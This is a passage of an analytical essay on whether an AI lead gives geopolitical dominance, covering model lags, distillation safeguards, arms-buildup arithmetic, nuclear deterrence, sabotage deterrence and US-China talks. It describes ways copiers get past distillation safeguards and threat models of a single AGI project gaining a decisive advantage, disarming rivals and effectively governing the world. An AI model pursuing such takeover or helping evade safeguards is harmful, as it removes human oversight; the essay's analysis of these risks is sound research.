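Withholding models also makes them harder to copy. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held back each model for six more months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or widen. The companies have also made distillation harder in other ways. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

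Those figures come from the companies, and copiers have alternatives. Resellers offer access to American models through foreign accounts, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. In programming, a model's edits and commands remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden, and a copier can check the code by running it. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

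Withholding a model also hurts the leader, because a model that nobody can buy earns nothing and spreads no further than its developer. High prices have a milder version of the same effect. El Financiero reports that Polsia, a San Francisco company that automates business tasks, cut its AI spending from $1 million to $100,000 a month by switching most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder would use Anthropic's models if cost were not a problem. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If a follower's model is good enough for most paid work, the follower can earn money and learn from that work while still months behind.

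### When AI does the research

Every lag in this section was measured while people still directed AI research. The same lags may not hold once AI takes over that work, because the leader's better model could then speed up the development of its own successor.

Suppose the follower is seven months behind, with ability measured in months of progress at the old pace. The leader automates its research and doubles its speed, while the follower continues as before. After a year, the leader has gained 24 months of progress and the follower 12, so the gap in ability has almost tripled, from 7 to 19. But the lag as usually measured, the time since the leader passed the follower's current level, has risen only from 7 months to 9.5.

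The example is extreme because, as Davidson replied to Kokotajlo, the follower would have AI too. Its own speed-up would come some months later, and the gap would stop growing once both moved at the new pace. Whether the follower could keep up would depend largely on computing power, since automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips. A 16-fold disadvantage could then hurt the follower much more than it has so far, particularly if it could no longer copy the results.

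The measurements don't yet show such a change. If rivals had failed to match the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, the gap between public models should have grown in 2026, but Epoch AI found only a slightly larger lag, and AISI found a smaller one on hacking tasks. Unreleased models could hide part of the difference. The pattern to watch for would be a gap in scores that widens while the lag in months stays roughly stable.

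### Countries without frontier AI

Leicht is less concerned with China than with the 193 countries that have no frontier developer to tax or regulate. They would face AI-equipped criminals and cheaper foreign competitors whether or not they could use the best AI themselves. He does not predict that they would become poor, but even if they kept growing at the ordinary pace, the leading economies could grow so much faster that these countries' exports would buy only a small share of world output and they would have little to offer in a negotiation.

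He accepts for the sake of argument that AI will transform the economy and that American developers will capture most of the gains, so his conclusion depends on the earlier steps of the strong claim. His conclusion also depends on what a country sells. A supplier's power is proportional to what its customer would lose without the product, which can be far more than the price. If an import worth 0.1 percent of the leader's output keeps a tenth of its economy running, losing that import would cost the leader a hundred times what it pays. The Netherlands has this kind of power through ASML. Such power lasts only until the leader learns to make the product itself, and advanced AI might shorten that time.

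Leicht expects attempts to build a domestic AI industry behind trade barriers to fail, though many governments would prefer that approach. Companies that had to use inferior domestic AI would become less competitive, so the government would have to protect them too, and then their customers. South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world when they opened up again. A slow-growing country would find it harder to reopen the longer it waited if another economy were growing by 30 percent a year.

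Open models offer a less expensive alternative. Airbnb and DoorDash already run Chinese models on local servers, and a government could do the same without building a frontier model or asking Washington for access. Its models would be some months behind the frontier, but it would control them. Leicht objects that the supply may not last, because the cost of computing keeps rising and Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open release. A country could keep the models it had already downloaded, but its lag would grow by a month every month if no new ones appeared.

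## Judging whether an economic lead gives military and political power

A country that produced ten times as much as its rival would still have to turn that output into weapons, then use or threaten to use them to change the rival's behavior. Building the weapons takes years, and a rival with nuclear weapons could still resist the pressure.

### How output becomes arms

To match the leader's military spending, a rival has to spend this share of its own output:

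leader's military share × (leader's output / rival's output)

If the leader spends 3 percent of GDP on arms, a rival with half its output has to spend 6 percent to match it, and a rival with a tenth has to spend 30 percent. A rival with less than 3 percent of the leader's output cannot match it even by spending everything. If two equal economies grew at 30 and 3 percent a year, the slower one would need to spend about 30 percent of its GDP after ten years and nearly all of it after fifteen.

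Countries fighting for survival have spent 30 percent or more of GDP on their militaries. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Ukraine's military spending at 34 percent of GDP in 2024, when foreign aid paid for much of the government's other work. The Soviet Union devoted about 60 percent of its output to the war in 1943. The Cold War is a better guide to a long rivalry, and Western estimates of Soviet military spending during it centre on about 15 percent of GDP. A rival spending 15 percent could match the military budget of a leader spending 3 percent only if its economy were at least a fifth the size of the leader's.

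A poorer rival usually pays less for soldiers and weapons. If they cost half as much, a rival with a tenth of the leader's output can match the leader's military with 15 percent of its GDP instead of 30. It may also need less if it only wants to defend itself. By a common rule of thumb, a ground attack requires three times the defender's strength. If this were true of whole armed forces, the rival would need to spend only 10 percent of its GDP, even without lower costs. It could defend itself until its output fell to a hundredth of the leader's, when defense would take its entire GDP.

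Military strength also changes more slowly than output, because a country builds up its stock of arms over many years. The table shows two countries that start equal and always spend 3 percent of GDP on arms. One grows by 30 percent a year and the other by 3 percent.

| Years | Leader's output, as a multiple of the rival's | Leader's stock of arms, if 5% wears out a year | Leader's stock of arms, if 50% wears out a year |
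|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 3.3 | 8.6 |

The 5 percent column suits warships and aircraft, which can serve for decades. In that column, the leader has more than ten times the output after ten years but only about three times the arms, because much of each country's arsenal dates from when they were equal. The 50 percent column is closer to cheap drones that armies use up within months. If drones decide future wars, an economic lead would therefore become a military one much sooner.

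The leader could also spend more on its military. If it spent 10 percent of GDP, its stock of long-lived arms after five years would be 3.1 times the rival's instead of 1.4 times. If the rival also raised its spending to 10 percent, the ratio would be only 1.7.

Developing a new weapon takes longer than building more of an existing one. American factories built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944, up from fewer than 13,000 in 1940. But the F-35 fighter took almost 14 years to get from its development contract to its first operational squadron. AI could shorten the design work, though crews would still have to test new aircraft and learn to use them.

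### What remains after basic needs

Even without these delays, total output can be a poor guide to power. During the Opium Wars, China's GDP and military budget were more than twice Britain's, and China's army of 800,000 faced a British force of 7,000. China lost because it spent most of its output on feeding and governing its huge population.

Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that analysts should subtract the cost of policing, protecting and serving a country's people before comparing its power with that of other countries. Few countries publish those costs, so he uses GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a substitute. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces the idea of combining total and per-person output to the economic historian Paul Bairoch.

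If the United States produces 25 percent of world output and China produces 20 percent with four times as many people, American GDP is 1.25 times China's and American GDP per person is five times China's. Beckley's measure multiplies these two ratios, which makes the United States 6.25 times as powerful as China, a much larger lead than its lead in GDP alone.

When one country grows much faster than another, the relative gap in surplus widens even faster than the relative gap in output. Suppose two countries each need 80 units of output to meet their people's basic needs, and the leader produces 1,000 units while its rival produces 100. The leader's output is ten times the rival's, but its surplus is 46 times as large, at 920 units to 20. If the leader spends 3 percent of its output on arms, the rival could match those 30 units only by cutting into basic needs.

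Beckley's shortcut exaggerates the gap here, because it would make the leader 100 times as powerful if the two populations were equal. It would be even less useful if machines did most of the work. Once a country produced 10,000 units, needs of 80 would hardly matter, so dividing by population would understate the power of a populous country.

### Why a small technological lead might be decisive

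Technology could let a country win without a large economic lead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that whether this happens depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level to superintelligent. In the past technology races he reviewed, the runner-up was typically between a few months and a few years behind. If the rise takes days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second began, and it could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might then create a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

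Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a slower rise could have the same result. He imagined rating countries' military strength the way chess players are rated, where a 400-point lead gives about a 90 percent chance of winning. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had such a lead over the whole world of 30 years earlier. His examples include Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910, and the iron steamships that made the best wooden fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade.

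He then assumed that AI would make progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. A 30-year lead would shrink to between about four months and three years, and companies often have leads that long. He put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo's later correction concerns whether a project could keep its lead as progress accelerates. He still thinks a lead of that length would be enough. But his scaling works only if weapons production speeds up as much as research does. If factories double their output once a year, a four-month lead gives the leader only 1.26 times its rival's output, whatever its laboratories have discovered.

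New weapons can also make the leader's own arsenal obsolete. Britain had the largest fleet in the world when it launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906. The new ship outclassed every older battleship, including Britain's own. Germany began building similar ships the next year, and Britain's older ships counted for much less in the race that followed.

Other countries could also join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo replied that they would find it harder to share AI research than trade, because research depends on a few talented people working closely together. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose views he was disputing, accepted that a major country could get far enough ahead to win a war easily. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano doubted only that a company could do so. Kokotajlo answered that a company that could gain control of the American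 government, through lobbying and more underhand methods, would not have to fight it.

Aschenbrenner claims that the advantage could be decisive even against nuclear weapons. He suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

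North Korea produces roughly a thousandth as much as the United States, a gap larger than almost any discussed in the earlier sections. Yet its nuclear weapons, its artillery in range of Seoul and its alliance with China have made attacking it extremely risky. A state that can destroy a few cities can deter an attack without matching its enemy's spending.

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to stop nearly every warhead. Suppose a country has 100 warheads and an attack has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent. If missile defences also stop 90 percent of the survivors, the chance that none gets through rises to 61 percent. With 600 warheads, roughly China's total in 2025, that chance falls to 5 percent.

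This calculation treats each warhead separately, but an attacker that misses one submarine leaves all of that submarine's missiles intact, and one that disables the command system may stop every launch. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered submarines, command systems and missile defence and concluded that nuclear deterrence would probably survive AI.

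AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, and cheap underwater drones could carry those sensors across a wide area. But the oceans are vast and noisy, and light and radio waves travel only short distances through water. China's missile submarines are more at risk than American ones because China has only about six, and they are noisier and have to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Pacific.

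Superhuman hacking would be most useful for disabling command systems, but governments have prepared for the loss of communications. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commands what to do if a nuclear attack destroys the government, and hackers can't alter the letters because they are on paper in a safe. Russia has a system called Perimeter to order retaliation even if its leaders are dead. An attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real system, so it would have to risk its cities on a method it had never fully tested.

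The existing American missile defence system against long-range missiles has hit its target in just over half of its tests. Aschenbrenner's answer is to build interceptors in very large numbers, which a country with a huge industrial lead could afford. A rival could respond with decoys, more missiles or other ways to deliver a bomb, and many of these cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

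The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Their evidence is a good reason not to treat deterrence as permanent. But the leading country would still have to gain the ability to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before the rival noticed and adapted, which could be as simple as building more warheads.

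A rival might also react to a threat that doesn't exist. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND found in 2018 that AI's effect on nuclear strategy could depend as much on what governments believe AI can do as on what it actually does. A government that feared losing its missiles might prepare to launch them at the first warning, which would make accidental war more likely.

Secure nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but they can't make foreigners buy a country's exports or stop its allies from changing sides. A nuclear-armed country that fell behind economically could therefore keep its independence but lose most of its influence.

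### Why the American nuclear monopoly did not bring domination

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and had by far the largest economy. It still did not dominate the Soviet Union, which rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, imposed communist governments across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, none kept assembled. Bombing might not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying Western Europe, and American voters wanted their soldiers home. Some people proposed threatening or attacking the Soviet Union while it had no bomb, but President Truman refused.

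Defenders of the strong claim can reply that superintelligence would be far more useful than a few dozen bombs, because it could also design weapons, run factories and plan a campaign. It might offer a way to disarm a rival without mass killing, which would remove one of Truman's reasons for restraint. This is plausible if the AI can do all of it before the lead ends. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, much longer than any lead in AI models measured so far, and American leaders still spent much of it working out how the new weapon could be used.

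### Whether a government would use its lead

Officials would have to know they had a lead before they could use it. The most capable system might exist only inside a company, and tests might not show what it could do in a war. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what "winning" would look like.

Commanders would then have to trust AI with operations where failure could mean nuclear retaliation. Establishing reliability takes time, so the leading country might have to use much of a seven-month lead for testing. Skipping tests would save time but raise the risk of a disastrous mistake.

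*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants responded to a crisis caused by advanced AI. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the usual procedures. So belief in a decisive lead could make a government act faster, even if the belief was wrong. However, participants in the exercises did not have to live with the consequences.

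### Why an expected lead could cause a war

A country that expects a rival to outgrow it may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why the two might fail to reach a deal that would leave both better off. The rising country can promise to be generous later, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is stronger. Fearon called this a commitment problem, and Robert Powell showed in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power make it dangerous.

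Suppose a leader and a follower dispute a region worth 10 a year for the next ten years, or 100 in total. The follower would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, and a war would cost each side 15. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 to the follower. If it waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 10 percent. A war over the remaining 90 would then be worth 0.1 × 90 − 15 = −6 to it, so the leader could take the whole region. Even if the leader gave up this year's 10 to keep the peace, the follower would do better to fight now.

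An agreement that gave the leader 60 and the follower 40 over the decade would be better for both than war, which is worth 35 to each. But the leader would have a strong incentive to break the agreement after the first year.

If the follower's chance of winning fell only from 50 to 46 percent, a war next year would still be worth 26.4 to it. Adding this year's 10 makes 36.4, which is more than the 35 from fighting now, so the two could keep the peace. In this example, war becomes worthwhile only if the chance falls by more than about 5.6 percentage points in a year.

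How quickly a country can turn output into arms therefore matters for peace as well as for power. If two equally strong countries each had a chance of winning equal to their share of combined strength, and strength rose immediately with output, a year of 30 percent growth for the leader and 3 percent for the follower would cut the follower's chance from 50 to 44.2 percent, just enough to cause war. With the slow-wearing arms in the table, the chance would fall by only half a percentage point in the first year. A sudden advantage in hacking or in finding submarines would be more dangerous than fast GDP growth, because it could shift the balance within months.

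Nuclear weapons reduce the follower's incentive to fight by raising the cost of war. If war cost each side 60 instead of 15, fighting now would be worth −10 to the follower, and it would rather accept decline.

A rival's expected lead can be a reason for war, but it doesn't make war inevitable. German generals were more willing to go to war in 1914 because they feared Russia's growing army, which was due to complete a major expansion by 1917. Britain, however, let the United States overtake it without a war.

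One way to ease the commitment problem is to let each side see what the other is doing. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now propose this in a plan called *AI 2040*. Lawfare describes it as a plan to delay superintelligence, in which the United States and China would be extremely open about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect states to act before a rival's lead becomes decisive. They argue that a state which tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project, which they could do by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement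 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the two dangers behind the MAIM proposal as a rival's economic power and AI superweapons, such as advanced drone swarms or decisive cyberweapons.

Researchers at RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among others, have questioned whether the threat of sabotage would work. A rival would have to sabotage an AI project before the danger was obvious, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. If progress came mainly from better software running on existing chips, there might be no new construction for satellites to detect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate and allow some inspection of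 AI projects. Inspection would help, but the leading state would have to reveal some of what it most wanted to hide.

Sabotage also has to delay the leader for long enough. If China were seven months behind, an attack that delayed American developers by four months would leave them three months ahead. A company with spare chips might replace a destroyed data centre in about four months, the time xAI took to build one in Memphis. China might therefore have to attack many sites or keep attacking, and either would increase the risk of war. To reduce that risk, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building data centres far from cities, so that fewer people would die in an attack.

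The threat might still make a leader more cautious, even if it could not stop a determined one. An attacker loses much less by hacking than by going to war, so in the earlier example a follower would find hacking worthwhile sooner. The smaller loss makes the threat more believable but also makes a first attack more likely.

Countries could also hold back because they fear AI itself. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine the race and finds that shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

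Suppose two countries can each race for a decisive lead or hold back. Winning is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth 0, and an even outcome is worth 50. Without other risks, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Now suppose that if either country races, there is a chance q of a catastrophe that leaves both with −100. If the other country holds back, holding back is worth 50 and racing is worth 100 − 200q, so holding back is better once q exceeds 25 percent. But if the other country races, racing is still better. Fear of catastrophe therefore leads countries to hold back only if each government can check that the other is doing the same.

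### What the published scenarios assume

Several groups have examined how AGI might affect the balance of power. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, presents eight scenarios informed by 26 interviews.

| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| United States gains power | A coalition of democracies leads | The United States dominates, as in the 1990s |
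| Its adversaries gain power | A second cold war between equals | China dominates |
| Both lose power | AGI spreads to companies, criminals and other groups | An AGI coup |
| AGI development stops | A treaty after a serious accident | War |

Only two of RAND's eight scenarios have one country dominating the world, but RAND chose the scenarios for their potential impact, so this count doesn't show how probable dominance is. The scenario in which the United States dominates requires other countries to be more than a year behind in creating AGI and several years behind in applying it. It also requires AI to favour attack over defence, and the United States to depend far less on foreign suppliers. In the scenario with a coalition of democracies, neither attack nor defence has the advantage, and AGI doesn't quickly upset the military balance.

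Pavel and colleagues also admit that a technical lead might not bring any geopolitical advantage, because a fast follower might get most of the benefits. They leave out a scenario in which the United States and China both gain power over everyone else, which the measured lags make quite plausible.

Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The worlds differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

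| AI progress and copying | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | A contest like an arms race | The United States stands alone |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Superintelligence spreads widely | A brief American lead |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | A long contest in innovation | A comfortable American lead |
| Limited AI, easy to copy | A contest to sell AI abroad | AI spreads like earlier technologies |

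A lasting, decisive lead fits only the first row, in which superintelligence is hard to copy. If, for illustration, superintelligence has a 50 percent chance and would be hard to copy in 30 percent of those cases, the first row has a probability of 15 percent. An analyst using this method has to state both inputs. The columns are less stable than the rows, because Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first.

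They recommend that governments choose the world they think most likely, then check whether their policies would also work in the others. A secret national project might make sense in the top left of the table, but in the bottom row it would waste money, because rivals would soon copy the results and the gains would go to whoever sold the most AI.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative note, describes the most extreme possibility, that the first AGI project could end up governing the world. Whoever runs the project decides whom the AGI obeys. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project could quickly automate the economy, build an army and disarm other powers without bloodshed. It would then effectively be a world government, even if nobody had planned one.

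Forethought thinks a company is less likely than a country or a coalition to turn an economic lead into military and political power, because its own government could take it over. If a country led, others could threaten war or refuse to supply essential parts for chipmaking unless it shared its AI. A coalition would be harder to resist, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer strong opponents outside.

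The note recommends that a coalition of democracies run the first AGI project under a temporary agreement and give outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Those assurances face the commitment problem, because a project strong enough to govern the world could also break its promises, unless its members had built limits into the AI while others could still check those limits.

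### How governments behaved in late 2026

American and Chinese policy in 2026 combined competition with limited cooperation. Washington's 2025 AI strategy calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, and the export controls described earlier aim to keep China behind. China's State Council has put more emphasis on using AI. Its 2025 plan aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan resembles the right-hand column of Sullivan and Feldman's table, although Chinese laboratories' work on frontier models fits the left-hand column.

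In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American statement calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese statement calls them the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected the next meeting by November.

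The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, but warned against illusions about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

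An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. It does not limit how fast either country develops AI, and neither statement mentions inspections. The agreement therefore does not address the commitment problem, though the two governments could later use the meetings to negotiate limits.
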